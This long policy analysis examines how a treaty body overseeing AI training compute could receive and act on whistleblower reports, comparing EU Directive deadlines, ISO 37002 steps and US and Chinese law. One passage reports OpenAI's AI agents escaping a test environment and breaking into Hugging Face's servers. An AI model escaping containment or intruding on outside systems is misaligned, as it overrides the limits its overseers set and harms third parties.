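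Baker and colleagues treat small, loyal teams as the most serious weakness. They suggest several incentives to talk, including financial rewards, asylum and training that presents reporting as legitimate. They are unsure whether any of these would work against a state that made a major effort to keep its staff loyal and limit what each person knows. They also raise the possibility that, as AI replaces some human witnesses, developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. Humans could remove that behaviour, but anyone who did could become a witness.

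According to Baker and colleagues, people outside the core team who might notice a secret project include suppliers, security guards, and finance, procurement and legal staff. A state that also wanted to deceive monitoring devices inside the hardware would probably need hardware security specialists. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has 200 or more. A treaty body could invite nearly all of them for less than it would cost to cover one large lab.

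### When the home state does not cooperate

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the regular visits depend on the state's cooperation. The state has to allow the building, order its labs to send people, and let them go in without a listening device. If a company is hiding a training run from a government that wants to honour the treaty, the government has a strong reason to help, and the visits should work well. The government could even make attendance a condition of running a data centre.

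A government that ordered the violation has the opposite incentive, but it cannot refuse in secret, because the treaty body will notice if nobody comes. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors of nuclear sites can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could make refusal a breach. This gives the visits an advantage over a ban on retaliation, which a government can ignore without anyone outside the country knowing.

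The government could instead send everyone on time and interrogate them afterwards. The treaty should forbid that, but the treaty body could not see it happen. To be sure nobody talked, the government would have to frighten every visitor, including many who knew nothing about the violation and might wonder why their government was so worried. Any of them could describe the interrogation at the next visit, and the treaty body would then have a breach to investigate even if it had not yet found any undeclared chips.

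## From receipt to feedback: steps and deadlines

Delivering a report safely to the treaty body helps only if someone there acts on it promptly, because an AI violation may be over within weeks. ISO 37002 describes the steps that should follow a report, and Article 11 of the Directive sets deadlines for some of them.

Suppose a lab starts a secret training run on 1,000 H100 chips, planned to last 90 days, and an engineer reports it on day 10. By then, the chips running at full speed have done about 85% of the computation that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows. They pass the limit on day 12 and reach 7.7 times that amount by day 90. The engineer can report before day 12 because the Directive and the draft agreement both cover reports of breaches that have not yet happened.

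### The four steps of ISO 37002

ISO 37002 divides the handling of a report into receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. WeMoral's commercial guide to the standard, also titled *ISO 37002*, describes what each step involves.

The receiving stage covers the reporting channels and the first reply. ISO 37002 suggests an immediate automatic acknowledgement, then a personal message within three working days. PECB's *ISO 37002:2021 Whistleblowing management systems*, a white paper from a training and certification company, notes that the guidelines use the verb "should" throughout, so replying after two weeks would go against the guidance without breaking a rule.

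Assessment begins with what ISO calls triage, which means categorising the report, deciding how urgent it is, taking any preliminary measures and assigning it to a handler. These decisions depend mainly on how likely the wrongdoing is and how much harm it could do. According to WeMoral, the assessors also consider whether the matter belongs with the police or a regulator, whether the reporter is in immediate danger, and whether to secure evidence before telling anyone about the report.

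That last question is urgent in the engineer's case. A company investigating itself can copy a server before it interviews the person who runs it. The treaty body has no access to the lab's servers, and the lab can wipe them. The body can only preserve evidence outside the lab, for instance by saving the chip data it already holds and ordering satellite images of the building before the lab suspects anything. It could do both on the day the report arrives.

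Under ISO 37002, addressing a report means investigating it and then putting things right. The standard allows an outside party to carry out the investigation or even impose one on the organisation, so an inspection by a treaty body fits the first part of the definition. The second part fits less well, because a treaty body has to pass its findings to a council of governments and wait for it to act, whereas a company that finds a forbidden project can shut it down the same day.

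The last step is to conclude the case. The organisation records its findings, tells the reporter the result, asks for her feedback on the process, and keeps checking for retaliation against her. WeMoral says weak programmes usually skip this step. A treaty body could do all of this under its own rules, except watch for retaliation in a foreign country.

Vandekerckhove of the ISO working group told EQS it is a myth that simply getting more people to report improves a business, because badly handled reports let the wrongdoing grow and demotivate the employee. A treaty body should take this seriously, since most proposals for AI whistleblowing concentrate on getting insiders to report, and even the detailed draft agreement has almost nothing on what the office does after receiving a report.

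### What Article 11 requires

The European Union gives competent authorities seven days to acknowledge a report, unless the reporter asks them not to or they reasonably believe that a reply would risk exposing her identity. A treaty body should instead send nothing unless the reporter has chosen how to receive a reply. An automatic email might be the first thing that a government's monitoring software detects. A code that appears on the screen when she submits the form would acknowledge the report without any later message.

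Authorities must then "diligently follow up", but the Directive sets no deadline for this step. Article 5 defines follow-up as any action to assess whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, to address the breach, including closing the procedure. An authority could wait until the eleventh week to open its investigation without missing a deadline, although a court might well decide that a ten-week delay was not diligent.

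The Directive requires the authority to give the reporter feedback, meaning information on what it has done or plans to do, and why. It must do this within a reasonable time of no more than three months, or six months "in duly justified cases". Because plans count, an authority can meet the deadline with a letter saying that it intends to investigate.

Article 11 does not specify when the authority's three months begin, whereas under Article 9 an employer's three months run from the acknowledgement, or from the end of the seven days if the employer sent none. Article 11 also does not require the authority to tell the reporter that it is taking six months instead of three, so she may not know when feedback is due. A treaty could settle both points in a sentence.

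Finally, the authority must tell the reporter the outcome of any investigation her report triggered. This duty has no deadline and depends on procedures in national law.

Under the Directive, member states may let authorities close clearly minor or repetitive cases, as long as the authorities tell the reporter why. A treaty body might call a case clearly minor if a declaration lists 4,998 chips in a hall with 5,000. A report counts as repetitive only if the authority has already finished with the earlier one. This limit suits a treaty body, because a second engineer who describes the same training run while handlers are still checking the first report is a valuable witness.

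When authorities deal with serious reports first during a flood of reports, the feedback deadline still applies to the others. If a rival state sent a treaty body 1,000 invented reports and each reply took an hour, a team of ten would spend two and a half working weeks on replies alone. That would be a nuisance, but the office could cope if it dealt first with a genuine report from a lab engineer.

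An authority that lacks the power to deal with a report must pass it securely to the competent authority and tell the reporter without delay that it has done so (Article 11(6)). This helps people who write to the wrong office. According to the NEIWA submission, reporters have to work out for themselves which authority is responsible, which places a heavy burden on them. A single treaty body would remove most of that burden for AI violations, but it would still receive reports on other subjects, such as accounting fraud at a lab. It should ask the reporter before passing such a report to her home state, because under the European rule she learns of the transfer only after it has happened, when a government she fears may already have her report.

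### A 90-day run, reported on day 10

The table shows the timeline for the engineer's report under both systems. It counts a month as 30 days and starts the feedback period on the day the report arrives. The right-hand column uses *Article X*, the web version of the draft agreement, which requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours after the treaty body calls for a challenge inspection.

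| Day of the run | Latest date under the Directive | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The report arrives | The report arrives |
| 13 | | Inspectors enter, if the council votes on day 12 |
| 17 | Acknowledgement | No rule |
| 89 | | Last vote that can get inspectors in before the run ends |
| 90 | The run ends | The run ends |
| 100 | Feedback in an ordinary case | No rule |
| 190 | Feedback in a duly justified case | No rule |
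| No limit | Start of the investigation, and final outcome | The council's vote |

Under the Directive, only the acknowledgement is certain to come before the run ends. The feedback is due ten days after the run ends, or about three months after if the authority uses the longer period. Reporting sooner would hardly have helped, since the feedback period is as long as the run.

If the engineer reports to her employer first, the delay is much longer. The lab has until day 17 to acknowledge her report and until day 107 to give feedback. If she waits for that feedback before going to the authority, the authority's three-month limit ends on day 197 and its six-month limit on day 287.

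These are the latest dates the law permits, so they do not show that European authorities always take that long. A competent authority can send inspectors on the day a report arrives. The legislators were thinking of problems such as procurement fraud and unsafe food packaging, for which three months without news is frustrating but usually tolerable. It would be a mistake to copy the three-month limit into an AI treaty just because it is the European figure.

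The draft agreement's 24-hour limit begins only when the treaty body calls for the inspection, after the council has approved it, so the process may be slower than it looks. Under *Article X*, the council has no deadline for requesting more information, proposing an inspection or deciding that no further action is warranted. The council could comply fully with the agreement and still argue until day 95, in which case inspectors would enter on day 96, six days after the lab had finished.

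Assembling the inspectors may also take time, because both the inspected state and the state that called for the inspection must approve the team. The treaty body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent most such delays. However, the draft does not specify who gives the second approval when an employee's report led to the inspection and no state called for it.

Each system therefore has a deadline that the other lacks. The European one limits how long the reporter waits for a response, and the one in the draft agreement limits how long a government can keep inspectors waiting. Neither limits the time between the report and the decision to act, so the engineer's 80 remaining days could run out before that decision.

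A treaty could limit that time as well. For example, it might allow one day for triage, ten to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the engineer, two for a panel of judges to review the file, one for the council to vote and one for access. Inspectors would then arrive by day 25, when the run was 28% complete. One day for the vote is plausible, since the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its council only twelve hours to stop a challenge inspection.

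Ten days may be too short to find independent evidence, and a council that must decide quickly may refuse an inspection it would have approved a month later. The treaty should therefore let the office bring a case back to the council when it learns more. The office should also treat the limits as maximums and vary the actual timing. If inspectors always came 15 days after a report, the lab could count back from their arrival to the date of the report and narrow its suspects to the few people who had learned of the run just before then.

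The training run in this example is a fairly easy case for the treaty body. A lab that wanted only a small violation could stop soon after day 12, before even this faster procedure was finished. For such short runs, the office would mostly be looking for evidence of a violation that had already happened, so securing that evidence on the first day would matter more than the date of the inspection.

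### What happens to reports in Europe

European experience suggests that the main difficulty comes after a report is acknowledged. NEIWA told the European Commission that authorities lack clear guidance on what it means to follow up on a report. According to one remark in its submission, the definition in Article 5 is so broad that virtually any procedure after receipt counts as follow-up. The same remark includes a proposal for a clear duty to review each report and, if there is a breach, to propose measures that the organisation must then take. Another contains a request for legal standards on how to conduct investigations and on the powers investigators should have.

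One complaint in the same submission is that the time for reviewing a report and referring it onward is quite short. Another is that investigations often take longer than three to six months, after which the Directive does not oblige anyone to keep the reporter informed. The submission proposes regular feedback throughout the investigation, with the results at the end. It also requests a limit of one year in extremely complex cases, partly because accused public bodies withhold documents or take too long to send them.

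Authorities have an interest in longer deadlines, but the explanation about missing documents is believable and matters for a treaty body. A government that is hiding a training run will not send the chip records. If the treaty body relied on written requests, the accused state would control how fast the investigation moved, and in a year it could complete four 90-day training runs. The right to enter a site within 24 hours is valuable because it does not depend on the state answering letters.

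Figures on speed are scarce. WeMoral reports industry benchmarks showing that the median case takes 69 days to close in Europe and 19 in North America. On the European timetable, the engineer's case would close on day 79, with eleven days of training left, and half of all cases would take longer. European employees also wait an average of 13 days before filing a report, compared with 8 in North America. These figures come from company reporting programmes, which handle many routine complaints, so they are a weak guide to how long a treaty body would need. They do suggest that the law doesn't determine how quickly cases close, since cases take longer in Europe even though its deadlines are stricter.

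Nobody can tell from official statistics how often European authorities meet the three-month deadline. Under Article 27, member states send the Commission yearly figures on reports, investigations and outcomes, but only if these are available centrally, and they do not have to include how long cases took. According to NEIWA, the data from many states are partial or incomplete, and often impossible to compare. A treaty body could avoid this problem by publishing its own average times from receipt to triage and from triage to closure, once it had enough cases that the averages would not identify anyone.

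The VoiceGuard project interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals who support them, such as lawyers and psychologists, in six member states. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) summarises the results for the Whistleblowing International Network. Internal channels often worked as "compliance theatre", and reports disappeared into a "black hole" of silence. Organisations' first response was typically to discredit the person instead of investigating the report.

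Luxembourg was the exception. There, 80% of respondents felt that the recipient had handled their report professionally, and 60% felt protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5% in the other five countries. The study covered only 16 whistleblowers in six countries, so 80% may mean four people out of five, and Luxembourg's result could easily be due to chance. The finding about silence is more reliable because it recurred across countries, although people who had a smooth experience are less likely to end up in such a study.

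These interviews mostly concern employers, whose managers may be the ones accused, so they are more relevant to a treaty body with an accused state on its council than to a food inspectorate. The treaty body would also have an innocent reason to stay silent, because most of its work would be secret. The engineer could not tell whether it was working on her report in secret or had lost her letter.

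### When silence makes it lawful to go public

Article 15(1)(a) of the Directive protects a reporter who goes public after reporting to the authority if "no appropriate action was taken" within the three- or six-month feedback period. The test is whether the authority acted, so if it sends her a letter and does nothing else, it has given feedback but she is still protected if she goes public. If it has been investigating but never wrote to her, the condition is not met, and she may lose her protection by publishing. Without feedback, she has no reliable way to know whether the authority has acted.

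Article 23 sets no penalties for authorities that miss deadlines, so the main pressure that the Directive itself puts on a slow authority is the prospect of a newspaper story.

This deadline would not apply to a treaty body, which is not a competent authority under the Directive. The treaty would need to set its own, and there is a decent case for doing so. Without a deadline, a council could suppress an inconvenient report by never discussing it. That would be risky if the reporter could speak publicly after a set date.

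But the European model would not transfer well. Under a three-month deadline, the engineer could go public on day 100, when the model already exists. Shortening the deadline to 30 days would let her go public on day 40, perhaps while the office was still gathering evidence, and the story would alert the lab, which could then move its chips. A rival state could also exploit the shorter deadline by deceiving an honest engineer with a forged document. The treaty body would find nothing and tell her little, and after 30 days she could publish the accusation with full protection, even though inspectors had never visited the site.

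The deadlines also leave the most dangerous step, public disclosure, to the reporter, who is the most exposed person involved. Even if she times it correctly, she might still be prosecuted, because the Directive does not change the law on classified information.

It would be better for the treaty body itself to make a stalled request public. Once the panel of judges had certified the evidence as credible, the council would have a few days to vote. If it did not, the office would notify every party to the treaty that a certified request was waiting. After perhaps 30 days, it would announce this publicly, naming the state but omitting the evidence. This would embarrass the governments that caused the delay, and the engineer could stay in her job. The office could not do this for a report it was unable to confirm, and the state might still guess that an insider had talked. Reporters should keep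 the right to go public as a last resort if the office misses its own deadline for replying.

Article 15(1)(b) lets some people go public at once, for example when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as "a risk of irreversible damage". Whether a training run qualifies is debatable. The lab would argue that training a model harms nobody until someone uses it. The engineer could reply that the lab can copy a finished model in minutes and that no inspector can be sure of finding every copy. For a run far above the limit, the engineer has the stronger argument, but she would be risking her career on a judge agreeing.

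A treaty could remove the doubt by listing such runs as an imminent danger. But anyone who discovered one could then go straight to the press, and the lab would learn of the leak before the treaty body acted. A narrower rule would protect immediate publication only if the reporter had no safe way to reach the treaty body, or if the run would end before inspectors could get there.

The other ground, a risk of retaliation or a low prospect of effective action, would cover almost everyone who wanted to report a state violation to a treaty body. The state could usually hide the evidence by moving the chips, and if it had a seat on the council, the treaty body itself would arguably be involved in the breach. An exception that wide would largely defeat the rule that people should report to the treaty body before going to the press. The remedy is to keep the accused state away from the report, so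 that reporters have less reason to think reporting is pointless.

### What the treaty body could tell the reporter

The duty to give feedback conflicts with the treaty body's duty to keep secrets. Under *Article X*, the division that receives reports must protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with the inspected state's sensitive information and pass to the council only what is pertinent to the treaty. Because inspectors can't share everything even with the council, the engineer is unlikely to receive their findings.

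The European definition of feedback would cause problems even before the inspection. It includes planned action, and a treaty body's most important planned action is a surprise visit. If the engineer knew the date, she could reveal it by accident, or the police could get it from her. The definition also includes the grounds for the action, and an explanation such as "satellite images of the cooling system support your account" would reveal what some government's satellites can see.

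A dishonest reporter could exploit detailed feedback. The home state, for example, could have a loyal employee report a secret site to find out whether the treaty body suspects it. If the body replied that it was already investigating, the state would know that it had to act. A good rule is therefore to tell reporters how their own report is progressing but nothing the office has learned from other sources.

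| Stage | What the treaty body could tell the engineer | What it should keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Her report has arrived, and the date of the next message | Whether anyone else has reported the site |
| Triage | The subject falls within the treaty, or which kind of authority deals with it | Whether the lab has declared the run |
| Checks | Work continues, with any questions about what she saw | Which records it is comparing, and any plan to inspect |
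| After an inspection | The inspectors have finished | What they found |
| Closure | One of four results: breach found, no breach found, not confirmed, or outside the treaty | The evidence for the result |

Handlers should also avoid revealing what the treaty body knows when they question the engineer. They can safely ask which floor the racks are on, but "Did you see the delivery on 3 March?" would show her that the body knows about a delivery. They should ask open questions and let her mention the delivery herself.

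The four results at closure would also reveal some information. "No breach found" could mean that the treaty body had secretly authorised the run, for example for medical research. Revealing this seems acceptable, because the reporter already knows that the run exists, and she may otherwise spend years believing that her colleagues got away with a crime. "Not confirmed" is more painful to receive, so the message should invite her to write again if she learns more and say plainly that the body does not think she lied.

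European law leaves some room for feedback this thin. National procedures govern how the final outcome is communicated, and rules on classified information remain in force. But Article 11 contains no secrecy exception specific to the three-month feedback, and a reporter in Brussels or Rome could reasonably expect more explanation than the table offers. A treaty body should publish the table, or something like it, so that people know before they report how little feedback they will get.

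Thin feedback makes it harder for the engineer to judge whether the body has acted properly. The panel of judges could help again by reading the file and confirming to her, in one sentence, that the office had taken appropriate action. She would have to trust the judges, but they would have no stake in the lab or the state. The treaty's clock would also have a clearer trigger than the European one, because she would no longer have to guess whether the office had acted. If the judges refused to confirm that it had acted appropriately, she would know she had grounds for going further.

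The office should send its messages on a fixed schedule, which would meet NEIWA's request for regular feedback. A short note every two weeks, even when nothing has changed, would show the engineer that her report had not been lost. A fixed schedule would also protect the inspection, because if the office wrote only when something happened, a sudden message would suggest to her, and to anyone else who saw it, that inspectors were coming. The notes could wait in an anonymous inbox until she could safely read them. In the example, she would have found five by the end of the run, and with luck the inspectors would have come between the first and the second.

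## Protection against retaliation across borders

Careful handling of reports makes it less likely that a lab or a government will identify a reporter, but it will sometimes fail, and she may then lose her job or face trial. Articles 19 to 24 of the Directive address this by requiring action from parliaments, courts and public authorities with power over her employer. A treaty body has no such power, so this part of the European model transfers least well.

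### What the Directive promises

Article 19 of the EU Whistleblowing Directive requires member states to prohibit all retaliation, including threats and attempts, and lists 15 forms, among them dismissal, demotion, bad references, psychiatric referrals and industry-wide blacklisting. AI researchers may fear blacklisting most, because few companies train the largest models and the industry is, according to Beri and Baker, relatively tight-knit. Blacklisting is also hard to prove if it consists of one manager phoning another.

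Under Article 21, a reporter who had reasonable grounds to believe that her report was necessary to reveal a breach has not broken any duty of secrecy, and her employer cannot win damages from her for defamation, copyright infringement or the disclosure of trade secrets. Article 21 also lets a reporter ask for interim relief, such as an order that keeps her in her job until the judgment, and for full compensation afterwards.

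The reversed burden of proof is probably the Directive's most valuable protection. Suppose a lab in Paris cites a restructuring when it dismisses an engineer in March, two months after she made a report. In an ordinary lawsuit she might have to prove the managers' real motive, and the evidence is in emails she can no longer read. Under Article 21(5) she has to show only that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and the lab must prove that it had "duly justified grounds", for instance by producing a redundancy list from the previous December, before she reported.

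Article 20 of the Directive gives reporters free and independent advice, legal aid, and help from the competent authorities, which may include a certificate that the reporter qualifies for protection. Article 23(1) requires penalties for anyone who hinders a report, retaliates, brings vexatious lawsuits or leaks a reporter's identity.

Under Article 24, no contract or private arbitration clause can waive these rights. OpenAI's exit agreements give lawmakers a reason to want such a rule. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), news broke in May 2024 that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law still allowed any lab to propose similar ones, and that the threat of a lawsuit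 can silence people even when the company would lose.

| Protection | Who has to act | What a treaty body could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation (19) | A parliament, then a labour court | Ask for an explanation, if the reporter agrees |
| Advice and legal aid (20) | A national authority | Pay for both |
| Immunity for the disclosure (21) | The court that hears the lawsuit or prosecution | Send that court a statement |
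| Reversed burden of proof (21) | The court that hears her claim | Confirm that she reported, and when |
| Interim relief and compensation (21) | A court that can give orders to the lab | Support her from its own budget |
| Penalties (23) | A regulator or criminal court | Discipline its own staff |
| No waiver by contract (24) | The court that reads the contract | Publish the rule |

The treaty body can therefore offer money, advice and evidence, but someone else has to compel the lab to act. Even a perfect national statute on the European model would leave a gap, because Article 5 of the Directive defines retaliation as occurring "in a work-related context". That definition covers a manager who cuts an engineer's pay for reporting, but probably not a police officer who takes her passport at the airport, although Article 19 lists the loss of a licence or permit as a form of retaliation.

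### State secrets and stolen documents

Article 3 leaves national security to the member states and does not affect their rules on classified information, and the immunity in Article 21(2) is subject to both. These limits hardly matter to a whistleblower at a food company, but they may remove a lab employee's protection entirely, because a government that orders a prohibited training run can classify the project and thereby decide whether she has immunity.

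A treaty could limit this exclusion without asking states to give up their secrets in general. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues requires parties to declare their data centres and chips to the technical body, so a state can hardly argue that a data centre's location is secret from that body. The treaty could therefore provide that no secrecy law applies when someone tells the treaty body a fact that the state had a duty to declare. Training methods and the military purpose of a model would stay secret. Governments would still dislike the rule, but they would concede much less than under a general exemption for whistleblowers.

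Article 21(3) contains another exclusion. A reporter is not liable for how she obtained information unless she committed a "self-standing" crime to get it, such as trespassing or hacking, the examples given in the Directive's preamble. An engineer who reads a usage dashboard open to her whole team is therefore not liable for that access. If she borrows a colleague's password to see the same dashboard, national criminal law still applies to her.

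This limit is reasonable in a country with ordinary criminal laws, but a violating state could make it a crime to copy any file from a lab. The treaty body's best defence is to rely less on documents. It should tell people not to take files or trespass, and to describe what they have seen from memory. A remembered address and a rough number of racks are enough to start checking satellite images.

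### How well the protections work in Europe

Three assessments from early 2026 give a good idea of how well these protections work in countries that mostly have independent courts. In the broadest, the Government Accountability Project and the Whistleblowing International Network compared all 27 national laws with 20 best-practice standards. Nowers reports an average score of 14.2 and a range from 10 to 18.

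The laws did best on who can claim protection (94.4% compliance), broad bans on retaliation (90.7%) and bans on gag clauses (88.9%). They did much worse on protection once a case is in court. About half fell short on full compensation, and about 44% on interim relief and on making individual managers liable. Compliance was lowest, at 14.8%, for "duty speech", meaning reports that people make as part of their job, so a safety researcher whose job is to find problems would have reason to worry.

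The average probably overstates how well the laws protect whistleblowers. Each standard counts equally, so a country could deny whistleblowers interim relief and full compensation and still score 18. The scores also measure what statutes contain, not how judges apply them. But the scores may be too low in some respects, because the scorers campaign for whistleblowers and some of their standards go further than the Directive. In Government Accountability Project's press release, *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026), its legal director Tom Devine complains that almost every country has "poison pills" that shrink or cancel the new rights, or make them dangerous to use.

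*How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026), a report for Transparency International, describes weak remedies and enforcement bodies that struggle in practice to prevent retaliation. According to Nowers's account of the report, courts rarely reinstate whistleblowers, and compensation is often slow or capped. Many laws copy the Directive's wording on the burden of proof without effectively shifting the burden to employers. Penalties range from €15 to €1 million, and authorities seldom impose them.

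The VoiceGuard interviews with whistleblowers and the professionals who support them help explain why a good statute may not be enough. Colleagues and managers often isolated or undermined whistleblowers, or spread the word to other employers, while simple dismissal was rare. Employment law tends to focus on more overt acts than these. Whistleblowers were harmed immediately but had to wait a long time for a judgment. Courts often capped the legal costs they awarded below what lawyers charge, so a whistleblower could win and still lose money. VoiceGuard therefore recommends that authorities have the power to cancel retaliation immediately, and that states pay legal and living costs while a case lasts.

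More than half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 well-known cases suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27% to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20% to 30%). Four people received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Whistleblowing damaged the person's career in 43% to 57% of cases. The rates are probably lower for whistleblowers in general, because retaliation helps make a case famous. The sample is also mostly American and includes few people whose own government was hunting for them.

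An AI treaty would need countries outside the European Union to pass whistleblower protection laws, and the record of the EU's membership candidates is discouraging. Candidates must match the Directive before they can join. Nowers reports that of the ten current and potential candidates Transparency International assessed, three have no comprehensive whistleblower law, six fall short on core requirements, and only Albania meets them. If the prospect of EU membership has produced one adequate law in ten countries so far, a single article in an AI treaty is unlikely to do better on its own.

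### A report from California

An engineer at a Californian lab who reported to a treaty body would have almost no protection under present American law.

A federal statute enacted in 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives people immunity under trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The staff of a treaty body are not American officials. The engineer could safely show the documents to a lawyer, but the immunity does not clearly cover a lawyer who then forwards them to an office in Geneva.

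The phrase "violation of law" also poses a difficulty, because a breach of the treaty might not be a breach of American law. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty can bind the United States internationally even though American courts cannot enforce it until Congress legislates. In a San Francisco court, the engineer might therefore be unable to rely on a treaty's promise to protect reporters.

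She would also risk prosecution. Under 18 U.S.C. 1831, stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government or "foreign instrumentality" carries up to 15 years in prison. That term covers bodies that a foreign government substantially controls, so an organisation with many members might fall outside it. But the paper version of the draft agreement requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the US and Chinese governments, so a prosecutor could argue that the engineer knew her report would benefit China.

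California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who manage them or can deal with the problem, but not to a treaty body. SB 53 also covers only staff whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not protect the engineer who runs the cluster or the electrician who wired it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had sought.

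The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from 2025, would be broader. According to Bullock and Arnold, it would protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers even if no law had been broken, and of security flaws that could let outsiders steal a model. It also has a no-waiver clause similar to Article 24 of the Directive. However, it would still protect only reports made to government officials or the company itself.

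If the lab is deceiving the American government, SB 53's short list of recipients does little harm, because the engineer can go to a federal authority, which has every reason to act and can inform the treaty body. If the federal government ordered the training run, California's attorney general is the only recipient on the list who answers to neither the company nor the president. Reporting to the attorney general might be useful for an unclassified project, but for a classified one, disclosing defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and a state attorney general would normally not be entitled.

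Congress and the California legislature could close much of this gap by adding the treaty body to each list of recipients and defining a violation of the treaty as a violation of law. These amendments would be easy to draft, but the treaty should make them a condition of its entry into force, because most EU members missed the deadline for writing the Whistleblowing Directive into national law.

### Three researchers and an outside evaluator

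OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026 shows how much can depend on who receives a disclosure. The dismissals followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

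OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why the three were dismissed. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote that the company gave the way he communicated with METR as its reason, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. According to the researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Both accounts are in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

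Later reports added detail but did not settle the dispute. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

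Whoever is right about the facts, the researchers probably had no protection as whistleblowers. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, co-author of the analysis of the federal bill, who commented before the details of the case emerged. Bullock said existing law protects California employees who disclose information to the government or within their company, but not those who disclose it to private third parties or the press. He added that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not be protected, though he did not conclude that OpenAI had been right to fire anyone.

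The result under the Directive would probably have been the same if the lab had been in Paris. Article 6 protects only people who report internally, report externally to a competent authority, or make a lawful public disclosure. METR is not a public authority, and a private chat does not make information public. Article 8(5) lets an employer appoint an outside company to run its internal channel, but inviting an evaluator to investigate one incident does not appoint it to that role. Without a protected report, there is no presumption of retaliation, and the whistleblowing rules would not require OpenAI to prove its grounds.

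The list of recipients should be short, because a long one would make it easier for competitors to obtain a lab's secrets, and outsiders can't easily tell a safety group from a front for a competitor. But a treaty body would probably employ outside experts, as OpenAI did. An engineer who answers a contractor's questions during an inspection, and adds something the contractor did not ask about, should not lose protection because the contractor was not on the list.

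The treaty should therefore protect reports to anyone authorised to act for the treaty body, including inspectors, contractors and the staff who receive employees on scheduled visits. The body could publish a register of these people so that employees could check a name before speaking. A reporter who mistakenly thought she was talking to the treaty body should keep her protection if she had reasonable grounds to think so.

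If Korbak's account is right, the case also involved duty speech. The treaty should protect duty speech, although only a small minority of European laws do.

A lab could ban disappearing messages for a respectable reason, such as keeping records for regulators, and then dismiss an engineer for breaking the ban without mentioning her report. If she had made a protected report, the reversed burden of proof would require the lab to justify the dismissal, and evidence that it had tolerated the same messages from other staff would count against it. The treaty should also forbid labs from searching devices for contact with the treaty body. Article 23(1)(a) of the Directive, which penalises hindering a report, is a possible basis for that rule, although the text does not mention searches.

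Protecting employees who report internally would not have solved everything at OpenAI. According to the House letter, which relies on *The New York Times*, two other employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The law protects the channel they used. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

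### A report from China

An engineer at a Chinese lab would face much greater danger. Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence to an organisation outside the country. The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison, but it can be life in especially serious cases. Article 113 permits the death penalty if the crime causes particularly grave harm.

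The engineer could not avoid this law by leaving out classified documents. China's Supreme People's Court has interpreted "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that concern national security and interests. The Counter-Espionage Law, as amended in 2023, also covers documents, data and other materials that relate to national security and interests but are not formally secret. The number of chips in an undeclared hall would almost certainly qualify. Prosecutors could instead treat the information as commercial and use a 2021 provision that punishes supplying trade secrets to foreign organisations.

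A local office of the treaty body would not change the engineer's position, because Chinese rules treat a foreign organisation's branches in China as foreign. The regular employee visits that Baker and colleagues propose would take place in such an office. Unless China first changed its law, an engineer who attended on her employer's instructions and answered a question truthfully could be committing a serious crime.

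China, like the United States, could make an exception for reports to the treaty body. Chinese citizens already have a constitutional right to report wrongdoing by officials to state organs. The exception would help protect an engineer whose company was deceiving the government, but it would offer little protection if the government itself had ordered a training run that violated the treaty. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and defendants in state-secrets cases often have closed trials and limited access to lawyers. American courts sometimes rule against the administration, even in security cases.

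Neither the United States nor China will legalise reports to a foreign organisation while the other prosecutes people for making them. The treaty should therefore require both countries' exceptions to take effect on the same day, and should let the treaty body check the text of each law in advance.

### Employees in other countries

Many people who know about a lab's activities work outside its home country, for a subsidiary or a supplier. *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* shows how easily a gap between two legal systems can leave them unprotected. Liu lived in Taiwan and was a compliance officer for the Chinese subsidiary of Siemens, a German company whose shares also traded in New York. He alleged that he had warned his superiors about improper payments to officials in China and North Korea, and that Siemens then reduced his responsibilities and dismissed him. He reported to the American securities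 regulator after losing his job, and sued under the American law that bans retaliation against people who report securities violations.

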